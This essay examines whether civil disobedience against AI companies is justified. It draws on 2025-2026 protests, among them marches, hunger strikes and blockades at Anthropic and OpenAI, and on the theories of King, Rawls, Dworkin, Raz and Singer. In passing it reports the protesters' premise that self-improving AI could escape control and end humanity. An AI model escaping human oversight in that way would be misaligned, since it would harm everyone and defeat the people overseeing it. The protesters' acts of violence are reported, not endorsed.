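# The ethics of civil disobedience against AI development

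## What AI protesters have done, and the terms for judging it

Civil disobedience means breaking a law openly, nonviolently and for reasons of conscience, to change a law, policy or practice. For example, someone protesting against a war might sit down in a road, wait for the police and give them their real name. In the mid-2020s a small number of people used civil disobedience against companies that build advanced artificial intelligence, and others used similar tactics, such as hunger strikes and interrupting conferences. Many of these protesters believe that AI could kill everyone. Can believing in such a threat justify breaking the law, disrupting other people's affairs or refusing food?

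### The claim behind the protests

The protesters claim that a few companies are racing to build superintelligence, which nobody will be able to control. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task, including science, business and military planning, by the margin that chess programs already have at chess. Protesters worry most about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design and train more capable successors with little or no human involvement. They argue that people cannot reliably tell what an AI system is aiming at, so a chain of successors could end in one whose aims leave no room for humans and which is too capable to switch off. They also argue that no company will drop out alone, because its rivals would carry on.

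Elliot Callender, a protest organiser, puts it more bluntly in Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026), saying a superhuman system will "break out once, and then it's game over". Some people who make this claim have worked inside the companies. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, joined a rally against RSI outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on 19 November 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*.

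AI companies concede part of the protesters' case. In May 2023 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Morgan, 2026). In the prospectus for its 2026 share sale, Anthropic acknowledged that it would not be safe to let AI systems design their successors unsupervised. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher who organises the group Stop the AI Race, points out in Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* that the laboratories' own chief executives call the risk real.

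But Anthropic concedes less in the prospectus than the protesters need. It can grant that unsupervised self-improvement would be unsafe and answer that it will keep people supervising, and the same prospectus discusses policy changes for that purpose. The remaining dispute is over whether supervision would survive competition, and how likely disaster is if it fails. The second question concerns extinction risk, the claimed probability that AI causes the death of all or nearly all humans. Unlike a forecaster's 30 per cent chance of rain, this probability can't be checked against a record of earlier cases, and estimates vary widely. People who worry about AI also don't all demand a halt. At the picnic where Marketplace met Callender, one guest called safety an engineering problem and another wanted heavy regulation and liability for harms.

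### What protesters have done

Marches are the mildest of the tactics, and they are lawful where marchers keep to the conditions authorities set. Hundreds of people marched through London with Pause AI UK on a weekend in November 2026 to demand a pause in the development of advanced systems, Yeni Şafak reported. In San Francisco, more than 100 people rallied outside Anthropic on 19 November, the day its shares began trading. Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026) reports about 400 people at a march in the city on 11 July, and Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reports dozens at another on 17 September. These numbers are small compared with those of older causes.

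Interrupting an event may or may not be illegal. In September 2026 a member of Pull The Plug, a British campaign group, stood up at a London conference on AI hosted by the design-software company Canva and made a speech until security staff removed her. She told the audience that AI had a ten per cent chance of killing everyone within a decade and demanded a moratorium on new data centres, according to Kurir's *AI krade od ljudi*, a Serbian report. Soon afterwards a cell of four from the same group planned to disrupt a tech-industry dinner at a London hotel, where an executive of the chip maker Nvidia was to speak. Two of them unfurled a banner and shouted while another filmed, staff wrestled them out of the door, and the group posted the video. This account comes from a Guardian report that Formosa Deportiva reposted. Heckling from a seat may break only the organiser's rules, but entering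 private premises to disrupt a lawful activity can amount to the English offence of aggravated trespass.

Hunger strikes are more dangerous for the protester. In September 2025 three men began refusing food outside the offices of Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London. On 23 November 2026 Callender began posting daily updates on his own strike at Anthropic, and *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that it was in its tenth day on 2 December. A person who sits on a public pavement and does not eat usually breaks no law, so the tests philosophers built for lawbreaking fit hunger strikes badly. Hunger strikes need separate treatment because they raise other moral questions, about the danger to the striker and the pressure that this danger puts on someone else.

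Protesters clearly break the law when they block doors. In February 2025, police arrested three members of the group Stop AI for trespass after a sit-in at OpenAI's headquarters, according to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. The group's repeated blockades there led to a criminal trial. On 19 November 2026, after the lawful rally, Stop AI members sat down in front of Anthropic's entrance. Police arrested four of them at the building owner's request and issued citations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*.

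Damage to property is a crime whatever the motive. In September 2026 vandals broke windows at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and at a nearby software company, and left graffiti calling for data centres to be burned. Far-left and anarchist groups protesting over both climate and AI have also claimed responsibility for attacks on infrastructure in France and Germany. Violence against people has been rarer. In April 2026 an attacker threw a petrol bomb at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, and that month another fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis politician.

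Not all of this was motivated by fear of extinction. The Indianapolis attacker objected to plans for data centres, and the French and German groups were also concerned about the climate. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned in Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) against conflating groups that want regulation or a pause with groups that want to destroy technology by force. In the Guardian's report, he expects more violence if public demands for accountability go unanswered.

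### What the groups permit

PauseAI, a confederation of campaign groups in 17 countries, sets the strictest limits on protest. Its code of conduct forbids violence and requires members to obey the law, Morgan reports. The reasons are partly strategic. Maxime Fournes, who heads its global organisation, told the Guardian that direct action is "extremely counterproductive", because it would provoke a public backlash and let the companies present their critics as criminals. He fears a form of what social scientists call the radical flank effect, in which a movement's radical wing raises or lowers support for its moderate wing. Wildcat strikers, for example, may make a union's official negotiators look reasonable to an employer, or they may turn the town against the whole union.

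Stop AI grew out of disagreement with PauseAI's rule against civil resistance. Two of its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, met through PauseAI and shared an interest in such resistance. Stop AI wants a permanent international ban on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks) and on superintelligence. It favours civil disobedience and declares non-violence the only acceptable form of resistance. In November 2025 Kirchner, angry over the group's direction and its refusal to give him access to its funds, hit its new leader several times in the head and, by the leader's account, declared that non-violence was over for him. Stop AI enforced its rule by expelling him, but it then had no control over what he did. When he disappeared, a member warned the police that he might be a danger to people at AI laboratories, and OpenAI locked down its offices.

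Pull The Plug, which started in January 2026 and has about 300 members, emphasizes disruption. Some of its activists came from the climate groups Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion, and one of the four who planned the hotel protest had glued herself to roads. An anonymous funder in the AI industry backs the group. The group's stated aim, according to Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), is to "give ordinary people a real say" in how society uses AI. That is a democratic complaint, and it could be sound even if AI posed no risk of extinction. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* describes movements against AI as often falling into two camps, one worried about existential threats and one about immediate harms. PauseAI and Pull The Plug nevertheless marched together in London in February 2026, with about 300 people at the peak.

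How alarmed people are about AI does not fully explain the methods they choose. Pho describes a gap between the urgency that AI safety advocates express and their openness to drastic measures. A critic could read this gap as evidence that the advocates do not quite believe what they claim, but it is equally consistent with Fournes's view that lawbreaking would make the catastrophe more likely.

### The kinds of disobedience

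Direct action means acting to hinder or stop a practice oneself, lawfully or not, instead of asking an authority to do so. For example, parents who have given up on the council might stand in the road outside a school to slow the traffic. Campaigners use the term more loosely. *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses it for strikes, sit-ins, blockades and "hacktivism" aimed at whoever causes the harm, after warnings and demonstrations have failed.

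Communicative disobedience is lawbreaking that aims to persuade the public or officials through its message, as when cyclists paint an unauthorised lane on a dangerous street and invite the local newspaper. Obstructive disobedience aims to stop an activity or make it harder or more expensive, whether or not anyone is persuaded, as when residents park across a quarry gate so that lorries cannot leave. Uncivil disobedience is principled lawbreaking that is covert, evasive, destructive, forceful or deliberately offensive. Examples include hiding a refugee and lying to the police about it, and smashing an office window for a cause.

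The AI protests are hard to classify as either obstruction or communication. Pull The Plug calls its interruptions direct action, but shouting at a dinner does not stop chip production, and much of the purpose was the video. Stop AI's sit-in at Anthropic looks obstructive because people sat in front of the doors, but Reichstadter described it to KTVU as a first step in mobilising mass action, which is a communicative purpose. The classification matters because a protest's purpose determines what counts as success. A blockade that stops no work may still succeed as an appeal, but if it is meant as an appeal and alienates its audience, it fails even if it keeps the doors shut.

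AI protesters mostly break trespass laws they don't object to, whereas a conscript who refuses an unjust draft disobeys the law he opposes. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called disobedience "policy-based" when it aims to change a policy the protester thinks dangerously wrong. He distinguished it from disobedience that claims a denied right or refuses to take part in an immoral act. Protest against an extinction threat is mainly policy-based, so its justification depends heavily on whether the protester has judged the danger correctly.

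### The tests, and three separate questions

Four more terms concern the conditions for breaking a law, and one example illustrates them all. A passer-by sees a small child in a locked car on a very hot day and smashes a window.

Last resort requires that lawful means have been tried in good faith, or would be useless or too slow. The passer-by meets this test, having tried the doors and looked for the driver, with the ambulance still twenty minutes away. Proportionality requires that the harm an act does is not excessive for the good it can be expected to do, and breaking a window to save a life meets that test too. The epistemic burden is what a person must know, check and be ready to defend before acting on a belief in a way that harms others. The burden is light here, since the passer-by should only have to look closely enough to see that the child is not a doll. If the owner of the car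 goes to the police, the passer-by can raise a necessity defence, the legal claim that breaking the law was the only reasonable way to prevent a greater harm.

An AI blockade differs from this rescue in that the protester relies on a disputed forecast, whereas the passer-by can see the child. Breaking the glass also ends the danger, while sitting at a door for an hour doesn't stop the company's research, so any good it does must come from persuasion or from many more people joining in. However, a protester who is right is trying to save everyone, and the harm to the company may be only a delayed working day. Much of the argument over these protests is about how far such high stakes can make up for such an uncertain and indirect effect.

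A settled answer on the tests would still leave some matters open, because disputes about protest tend to confuse three questions. The first is whether the act is justified, meaning that the protester had good enough reason to do it, all things considered. The second is whether the protester has a right to do it even if mistaken. A voter, for example, has a right to pick a candidate for silly reasons, and neighbours who think the vote foolish should not prevent it. The third is whether the state should punish the protester.

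Whether a protest was justified, whether the protesters had a right to it, and whether they should be punished are separate questions. If AI turns out to be harmless, the people who sat down at Anthropic's doors caused trouble for nothing. A defender could still hold that citizens have a right to limited disobedience over matters this grave, since a right that belonged only to people who later proved correct would be no use to anyone deciding what to do. If the protesters are correct about the danger, a court might still reasonably convict them, because a rule that excused every sincere believer in a catastrophe would also excuse people who blockade a clinic in the belief that vaccines kill. And a prosecutor might drop the charges against protesters who were plainly wrong because a trial would do no good.

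Stop AI combined two of these questions when it announced that the trial over its OpenAI blockades would be the first in which a jury considered the extinction threat from AI. Jurors decide whether defendants are guilty under the law as the judge explains it. They could acquit because the evidence was weak or because they sympathised with the defendants, and they could convict because the judge refused to let them hear a necessity defence. Neither verdict would settle whether the protesters were right to blockade OpenAI.

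## The case for open, non-violent lawbreaking as an appeal to the public

Liberal philosophers have mostly defended civil disobedience as an appeal to fellow citizens. The protester breaks a minor law in public and accepts the consequences in order to ask the majority to reconsider, but the majority still decides. The political theorist Guy Aitchison describes this as a standard liberal view. Its supporters accept that protesters under an authoritarian regime may need to coerce their rulers, but think that protesters in a broadly egalitarian democracy should persuade people instead.

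A small protest illustrates how the different versions of this view work. Suppose ten people believe that an AI company is building something that could kill everyone. They have written to legislators and joined lawful marches. They then sit in front of the company's main door with a banner for an hour, while staff use a side entrance. When the police arrest them, they give their real names and don't resist.

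### King's letter

Martin Luther King Jr. wrote the best-known defence of open lawbreaking in a jail cell in April 1963. A judge had banned marches and sit-ins in Birmingham, Alabama, and King had marched anyway. Eight white clergymen then published a statement that conceded Black residents suffered injustice but urged them to fight it only in the courts. King replied in his "Letter from Birmingham Jail" that negotiation had already failed. For example, a white civic group had promised that downtown department stores would take down their "Whites Only" signs but broke the promise.

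King agreed with the clergymen that sit-ins cause tension, and said that the protesters intended it. He argued that if a community refuses to negotiate, a protest can make it more uncomfortable to ignore an issue than to discuss it. He also said that protesters must break the unjust law openly and be willing to go to prison. He wrote that someone who does this to rouse the community's conscience is "expressing the highest respect for law".

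The ten people at the AI company meet those demands, and their hour at the door might get a neglected issue onto the local news. But King's argument for breaking the law fits them less well. He was writing about unjust laws, and one of his tests was whether the majority had imposed the law on people it kept from voting, as Alabama did. The ten can vote, and they don't object to trespass law. King added that even a fair law, such as one requiring permits for marches, becomes unjust when officials use it to uphold an unjust system. But trespass law also protects homes and hospitals, and nobody designed it to silence people who worry about AI.

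So the ten need a reason to break one law to protest something else. Suber (1999), in *Civil Disobedience*, notes that activists sometimes do this, and the usual justification is that some policies give a citizen nothing to disobey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* gives the example of a same-sex couple who live where the law forbids them to marry. They can't protest by marrying illegally, because no ceremony would count as a marriage. The AI protesters have the same problem, because they object to governments allowing companies to build dangerous systems, and a citizen can't disobey a policy that only gives companies permission.

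King only partly supports the liberal view, however, because by 1968 he thought that appeals to conscience were insufficient without "some form of constructive coercive power". People who want to obstruct AI companies can therefore cite him too.

### Rawls and the demand for a clear injustice

Most later philosophers have argued with the American political philosopher John Rawls's account of civil disobedience in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from that book, he assumes a nearly just democracy whose constitution the protesters accept as legitimate. The protesters appeal to principles of justice they share with the majority. They give fair notice and accept the legal consequences, which helps convince others that they are sincere. Rawls compares such protest to public speech, and writes that it may warn and admonish but is not itself a threat.

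The sit-in mostly fits this description. Rawls explicitly allows people to break trespass laws to protest something else. The ten gave no warning, but Dworkin pointed out that advance notice may let the police prevent the protest, and protesters can still make most of their appeal to the public without it. A blockade that continued every day until the company gave up would be different, because Rawls separates civil disobedience from "militant action and obstruction".

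It is harder to say whether their cause qualifies. Rawls would normally limit civil disobedience to "substantial and clear injustice", chiefly violations of equal basic liberties, such as denying a minority the vote or repressing its religion, and blatant denials of fair opportunity. He thinks economic arrangements can be unjust too, but he leaves out most disputes about economic policy because the injustice is harder to establish. Anyone can see that a law stops some citizens from voting, but judging whether a tax system is unfair to the poor takes economic theory, statistics and some guesswork, and self-interest easily distorts the answer. Rawls would leave such questions to ordinary politics as long as everyone's equal liberties are secure.

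A company that exposes people to a substantial risk of death without their consent plausibly commits the kind of injustice that can justify civil disobedience, since a person's safety from being killed is as basic as the right to vote. Suppose a firm stores explosives in the cellar of a block of flats without telling the tenants. The firm wrongs them even if nothing ever blows up, because it has risked their lives for its own profit. The protesters think AI companies are wronging everyone on Earth in the same way.

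People constantly impose small risks of death on one another without asking. Every driver endangers pedestrians, and airlines fly over the houses of people who never agreed to it. We tolerate this because the risks are small, most people benefit from cars and planes, and elected governments set the rules. AI companies could claim that their work meets the same conditions. Protesters would answer that the risk from AI is enormous and that governments have hardly begun to set rules. So whether imposing this risk is unjust depends heavily on its size, which experts disagree about.

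Their disagreement also makes it hard to call the injustice "clear". Rawls excluded tax policy as a target of civil disobedience because judging it depends on speculative theory, and estimates of extinction risk depend on the same kind of theory. The protesters could reply that they don't need to prove a specific probability. The heads of the leading companies signed the 2023 warning about extinction, so the companies can hardly call the danger fanciful. Anyone can understand the complaint that the companies are taking this risk without asking the public.

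The reply has some force, although an executive could say that he admitted no wrongdoing by signing a warning about AI in general, because his careful company makes disaster less likely. Even if the reply succeeds, it justifies less than many protesters want. It supports a demand that a democratic body decide how much risk companies may take, but not that this body choose a permanent ban, because voters could understand the danger and accept it.

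Some critics think Rawls drew the limit too narrowly. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that legitimate values such as security, which don't reduce wholly to justice, could motivate disobedience. Rawls himself presented his conditions as presumptions that allow exceptions. He set the limit partly because he thought the majority would respond more readily to a wrong it could recognise. If ordinary voters find the danger of AI easy to grasp, that reason is weaker for AI than for tax law.

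Rawls also requires that normal political appeals have already failed, and he asks groups with equally good claims to restrain themselves. If they all broke the law at once, they might drown out each other's appeals and weaken respect for the constitution. Ideally they would agree on how much disobedience each may use. AI protesters might claim priority because nothing matters as much as human extinction, but climate protesters also say they are preventing a catastrophe. Rawls expected every injured minority to think its claims as strong as any other's, so he advised presuming that the claims are equal.

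### Dworkin on policy and rights

Rawls's test requires people to agree that there is an injustice, and they often don't. Dworkin wanted a "working theory" that people could apply without first settling who was right. He presented "Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest" to a conference of the German Social Democratic Party in 1983, while protesters were opposing the stationing of new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe. He proposed judging a protest by the kind of conviction behind it, so that supporters and opponents of the missiles could reach the same verdict on it.

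Ronald Dworkin distinguished three kinds of civil disobedience. Integrity-based disobedience, a refusal to take part in an immoral act, seldom applies to AI, since no law forces anyone to build it. AI protesters could be practicing justice-based disobedience, which defends somebody's rights, or policy-based disobedience, which opposes a policy that they think will hurt everyone, including the majority that chose it.

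Dworkin then distinguished persuasive from non-persuasive means of protest, a distinction close to the one between communicative and obstructive disobedience. Non-persuasive means work by making a policy so burdensome that the majority gives it up while still believing in it. For example, drivers who object to a new road toll use persuasive means if they hold up traffic for one morning so that newspapers report their complaint. They use non-persuasive means if they hold up traffic every morning until the disruption forces the council to drop the toll.

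Ronald Dworkin saw little conflict between persuasive means and majority rule, because the majority remains free to listen and say no. He thought non-persuasive means could sometimes be acceptable against injustice, since a majority, however large, has no right to violate people's rights. But he rejected them in disputes over policy, where the protester accepts that the majority is entitled to decide what serves the common interest and merely thinks it has decided badly. A protester who then forces the majority to back down is claiming to know better than the majority what is good for it.

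Suppose the ten people at the AI company are making an argument about policy. They think racing to build superintelligence is reckless and that everyone, including the company's staff and customers, would be better off if the race stopped. Their sit-in is then acceptable only as a means of persuasion. They may try to get the public's attention, but not to wear the company down.

Even a sit-in meant to persuade the public is open to doubt. Dworkin concluded that civil disobedience against nuclear missiles was very difficult to justify, and AI may be similar. When Black students sat at a segregated lunch counter, the refusal to serve them showed onlookers the injustice. A banner at an office door can't show why a superintelligent system would be hard to control, and can only make people curious enough to find out.

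If the protesters are defending rights, the verdict changes. They would then say that everyone has a right not to be exposed to a serious danger of death without consent, and that companies are violating this right with the government's permission. If they are correct, the fact that voters elected the government isn't a sufficient reply. Once attempts to persuade had proved hopeless, Dworkin's scheme might even allow the protesters to raise the company's costs. The choice between the two descriptions of the protest makes little difference for a single hour at the door, but it may decide whether Dworkin could accept a blockade that lasts for weeks.

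The protesters can't turn AI from a policy question into a question of rights just by using the word "rights". The Oxford Philosophical Society's *Members' Day* quotes Dworkin's view that a right to disobey the law is a feature of the other rights people hold against their government. So the protesters must first show that a right against being put in danger exists, and how far it extends. Nobody has a right against a one-in-a-billion risk. If the right applies only to large dangers, then whether it covers AI depends on the same disputed forecasts that made AI look like a policy question.

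The claim of rights might also prove too much. *A Tolerated Margin of Mess?* gives a country's energy mix as an example of what Dworkin meant by a matter of policy. Yet some power stations pollute the air and shorten the lives of people who never agreed to it. If every such risk violated rights, energy and much else would stop being matters of policy. The political theorist Robert Goodin concluded that the line between justice and policy is flimsy and arbitrary, and argued that people should be able to disobey for the common good. Richard Norman's reply in *Radical Philosophy*, also called *Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest*, welcomed Dworkin's attempt at a working theory but rejected his conclusion about the missiles.

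Dworkin's distinction is still useful for AI if one asks whose lives are at stake. When an electorate accepts a danger to itself, a protester who forces it to stop overrides its judgement about its own interests. But American voters can't accept a danger on behalf of people in Kenya or Brazil, who have no vote in American elections. The rights argument is therefore strongest when protesters speak for people outside the electorate.

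### Accepting the penalty

King, Rawls and Dworkin disagree about why it matters whether protesters accept punishment. For King and Rawls, protesters who accept the penalty show respect for the legal system as a whole while rejecting one part of what it does, and they claim no private exemption from the law. Accepting the penalty is also evidence of sincerity, because few people would willingly go to jail for a cause they don't believe in.

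Accepting a penalty is stronger evidence of a protester's sincerity when the penalty is heavier. Birmingham's jailers put King alone in a dark cell without a mattress. Police gave only citations to the four Stop AI members at Anthropic's entrance, so an onlooker can infer much less about their sincerity. The four could reply that they didn't choose the penalty and couldn't have known beforehand exactly what it would be. Even a heavy penalty wouldn't show that a protester is right, since people also go to prison for false beliefs.

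The philosopher Candice Delmas thinks non-evasion requires only that protesters willingly submit to arrest and prosecution. They can then plead not guilty and defend themselves in court, which may persuade more people than a guilty plea would. Stop AI's hope of putting extinction risk before a jury is compatible with this kind of openness. The historian Howard Zinn went further, arguing that the state is wrong to punish morally justified disobedience, so supporters may protest against the arrests and sentences too.

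Dworkin thought accepting punishment was a good strategy for protesters who object to an injustice or a policy, but not a moral duty. His view seems right for the sit-in. If the ten ran away when the police arrived, viewers would probably focus on the escape and forget the argument. But if they faced ten years in prison for an hour's trespass, they could fight the sentence without casting doubt on their respect for the law.

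Accepting punishment does not settle how severe it should be. The legal scholar Kent Greenawalt set out the case for punishing protesters like any other trespassers. On this argument, officials who excuse justified lawbreaking will sometimes excuse the unjustified kind by mistake, and other people may draw the wrong lesson even when the officials get it right. Dworkin thought the state should be lenient whenever it can do so without great damage to its other policies. A small fine for an hour's trespass at a door would largely satisfy both arguments.

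### A right to protest even when mistaken

If the ten protesters are wrong and the company's AI is harmless, did they still have a right to sit there? For Rawls, people have a moral right to civil disobedience only when it is justified. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that a right to act has to cover bad choices as well as good ones, so anyone who claims a right to civil disobedience must grant it to people whose causes they oppose. On this view, if the ten have a right to their sit-in, people who want AI built faster have a similar right to sit at a regulator's door.

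Raz then denied that citizens of a liberal state have any such right. He argued that people have a right to take part in politics, and that when an illiberal state forbids some of what this right covers, its citizens may do those things anyway. A liberal state, as Raz defines it, already protects this right adequately in law, so its citizens do not need a further right to disobey. He still thought that particular acts of disobedience could be justified in a liberal state. On his account, whether the sit-in is justified depends on its merits. If the company really is endangering everyone, the ten may have acted well, but if they are mistaken, they cannot defend the sit-in by claiming a right to disobey.

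David Lefkowitz replies that legislatures have to stop debating at some point, and the side that loses a vote might have convinced the rest with more time or money. Luck therefore helps determine which views win. Lefkowitz thinks that a fair system should reduce the influence of luck, so the right to take part in politics includes a right to keep contesting a decision after the vote. He includes civil disobedience in that right if protesters restrain themselves and seek to persuade.

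AI policy is a good example of the inequality Lefkowitz has in mind. Anthropic and OpenAI can put their case to legislators every working day, while groups such as Pull The Plug are tiny by comparison. His argument covers the ten people at the door even if they are wrong about extinction risk, as long as reasonable people disagree about the risk and might have come to agree with them in a longer debate. Their hour-long sit-in is also too short to coerce the company. But it isn't obvious that disobedience corrects for luck. It gives extra attention to whoever is willing to face arrest, and retired people with savings can risk arrest more easily than a migrant worker whose visa is at stake.

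Kimberley Brownlee argues in *Conscience and Conviction* (2012) that people have a right to object on the basis of what they sincerely believe, and that this right covers civil disobedience even if the right to political participation doesn't. Objectors show their sincerity through their conduct. Concealing a protest to avoid detection casts doubt on the protester's seriousness. The ten who gave their names and explained themselves have met the standard, and would meet it whether the chance of disaster was 50 per cent or zero.

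But people hold terrible views sincerely. An essay on civilresistance.info describes how the Direct Action Committee Against Nuclear War, active in the late 1950s and early 1960s, appealed to individual conscience. The essay calls this an unsatisfactory justification by itself, partly because it rests on inner conviction when others might expect an appeal to widely shared principles. This objection is weaker against Brownlee's claim than against the Committee's, because she is defending a right and can agree that a sincere act is sometimes wrong. She would also let defendants explain in court why their convictions led them to act, though they could still face arrest and trial.

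One can also challenge Raz's picture of the liberal state. Real countries are more liberal in some respects than in others, and the law may protect free speech while a few people control who gets heard. Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher and anti-nuclear campaigner, complained that the people who run the media give unpopular views little space unless their supporters do something sensational. This complaint has less force for AI than for many earlier causes, because chief executives and former employees have publicised the risk of extinction, so the protesters already have a hearing. But they lack power over the decision, and Lefkowitz's argument fits that problem better than Russell's complaint does.

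### People who cannot vote

Rupert Read, in *Emergency action*, treats the right to disobey as "basically settled". Read, a British philosopher and former strategist and spokesman for Extinction Rebellion, is writing about climate change. He argues that it threatens civilisation, that conventional methods have failed, and that unborn generations can't vote or speak for themselves. He adds that philosophers almost never deny the right in such circumstances, and cites Rawls as a mainstream example. This overstates the agreement. Rawls required a clear injustice, Dworkin resisted disobedience over policy, and Raz denied that citizens of liberal states have the right.

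Read's point about unborn people is still a serious answer to anyone who says the protesters should respect the vote. A majority can reasonably expect people to accept its decisions if they had a say in them. *Can Climate Civil Disobedience Be Justified?* makes a similar point about children too young to vote and people in other countries. Both groups would die in the disaster AI protesters fear. If the ten say they are sitting at the door on behalf of a child in Lagos, pointing out that the company's home country holds free elections does not answer them.

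The argument is less convincing when made on behalf of the unborn. If governments fail to deal with climate change, future people will live in a damaged world and will be able to blame us, but if AI kills everyone, those people will never exist. Philosophers disagree about whether preventing someone's existence can wrong them, and a couple who choose not to have children don't seem to wrong anybody. The protesters could still say that the end of humanity would be a terrible loss, but this is a claim about what is valuable, not about unrepresented people whose rights the majority has ignored.

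Read's case also rests on an established danger. Scientists broadly agree that burning fossil fuels is warming the planet, but researchers have no similar consensus that AI will escape control. So someone can accept everything Read says about the climate and still doubt that the same right clearly applies to AI.

Read doesn't think people who have this right must use it. He says everyone has a duty to do something about an existential threat, but should do whatever is most effective. He has come to believe that disruption in Britain now does the climate movement more harm than good, and cites a 2023 YouGov poll in which 17 per cent of adults, and only 21 per cent of those aged 18 to 24, had a positive view of Just Stop Oil. Ten people convinced by Read could decide that they have every right to sit at the company's door but should spend the hour on something else.

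## The case for keeping to lawful protest in a democracy

The ten people blocking the AI company's door could have held their banner on the pavement without breaking the law. Some critics think they should have, because lawbreaking in a democracy is unfair to everyone who follows the rules. Others share the protesters' fear of AI but think lawbreaking will damage the cause. Either criticism could be right without the other, since whether a blockade is fair doesn't determine whether it works.

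### The vote as a fair compromise

Some citizens want companies to stop developing AI because they fear extinction, and others want them to hurry because AI might help cure diseases. They can't all get their way, so they need a method of deciding. Peter Singer defends voting as that method in *Democracy and disobedience* (1973), which begins with small, simple societies before turning to real states. A housing co-operative can illustrate his argument. Suppose its thirty members vote on whether to keep an old boiler. Eleven think it might explode, but nineteen vote to keep it.

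Singer thinks voting is a fair compromise between people who would each like to decide alone, because it gives everyone equal power. Any other method gives some people extra power, and those who get less have a reason to resist it. On this view, a vote is fair even if the majority is wrong. Viehoff (2014), in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, writes that a citizen who is asked why others ought to obey a law can reply that it came about "via procedures in which all of us had an equal say".

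Suppose the residents of a building vote nineteen to eleven to run a boiler that the minority thinks is dangerous, and one of the eleven padlocks the boiler room. He may be right about the danger, but he has overridden nineteen people who also think they are right and who each accepted having only one vote. Protesters who blockade an AI company until it gives up try to override the electorate in a similar way, because they use disruption to seek a policy they couldn't get by voting.

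Singer thinks people should be very reluctant to coerce a majority, but that a decision might be "so appalling that coercion is justified, whatever the risk". Few people would blame the man with the padlock if the boiler really was about to explode. AI protesters think they are in that position, but most of their fellow citizens aren't yet convinced.

Singer also accepts some open, non-violent lawbreaking after lawful means have failed, because protesters can use it to ask the majority to think again without forcing it to. His argument therefore counts against a long blockade but not against the ten people's hour-long protest at the door. A stricter democrat could still object to the shorter protest. If two hundred people march lawfully and no reporter comes, then ten people trespass and make the evening news, the ten have gained an unfair share of public attention by breaking a rule that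 the two hundred obeyed.

This complaint would be stronger if people's views otherwise received equal attention. In August 2025 a network of political committees called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour AI and oppose those who don't. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* The spending is lawful, but a small group of protesters can't match it. Singer's argument is strongest in an ideal democracy, and he asks in the same book how closely existing governments resemble one.

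The co-operative also voted on its boiler, whereas no electorate has voted on whether companies may build superintelligence. A critic could answer that legislatures decide by leaving things legal, as with video calls, which nobody voted to allow but a legislature can ban at any time. But a legislature's inaction is weaker evidence of consent than a vote. If one member had installed the boiler over a weekend, before any meeting, the padlock would look less like contempt for the others and more like a way to make sure the meeting happened.

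### Would protesters accept the same from their opponents?

Another way to test a tactic is to imagine opponents using it. Muller (2026), in *Liberal, Republican and Deliberative Democratic Civil Disobedience*, lists a version of this test among Rawls's conditions: protesters must accept that anyone who suffers a similar injustice may disobey in a similar way.

Suppose some cancer patients believe that AI will soon find treatments and that a pause would kill thousands of people a month, so they sit down for an hour in front of the office of a regulator who is drafting a moratorium. If the ten anti-AI protesters think this is outrageous, they are claiming a privilege for themselves. They can't justify it by saying that the patients are mistaken, because the patients say the same about them.

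The ten can probably accept the patients' sit-in. It takes an hour of the regulator's time, and both groups get a hearing. A blockade that lasts until the regulator drops the moratorium is much harder to accept. If each side may shut down whatever it considers deadly, policy will depend on who can keep more people in the street for longer. Opponents of AI have drawn a few hundred people to their marches and shouldn't expect to win that contest against such a wealthy industry.

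Protesters could reply that the cases differ because governments can lift a pause, but nobody can undo extinction. However, nobody can undo the death of a patient who was waiting for a drug either. The difference is that extinction would kill everyone, and how much weight that deserves depends on how likely extinction is, which the patients dispute.

The protesters might also say that whether breaking the law is justified depends on the evidence. Someone who smashes a car window to save a child can accept that others may do the same when a child is inside, but not when they only imagine one. This principle is sensible but difficult to apply to AI, because each group would be judging its own evidence. A protester who relies on it has to be willing to let outsiders check the evidence too.

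### Why PauseAI obeys the law

PauseAI prohibits lawbreaking partly because it fears a public backlash and partly because it worries that AI will become a partisan issue. Felix de Simone, organising director of PauseAI US, who began his career in environmental policy, told Transformer that climate change has become politically polarised in the United States and that campaigners on AI must avoid the same outcome "at all costs". A law to pause AI would be easier to pass and harder to repeal if both parties supported it. A conservative senator might listen to worried constituents at a town hall but not want to be photographed beside people in handcuffs.

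Lawful protest is also open to more people. A civil servant or an engineer on a work visa can join a march but may not be able to risk an arrest. And PauseAI is asking governments to pass a law that AI companies would have to obey. If its members ignored laws that got in their way, the companies could accuse them of hypocrisy.

Credibility matters especially to people making a claim this strange. Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher and writer, argues that a popular movement exposes serious safety organisations to "association with perceived crackpot protesters". But he expects any mass movement on AI to oversimplify the issue and push for unworkable policies, so if he is right, even PauseAI's lawful marches carry some of the same danger. Cathy Rogers, a research consultant at Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, thinks experts who worry about this underestimate the public's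 ability to understand complicated subjects.

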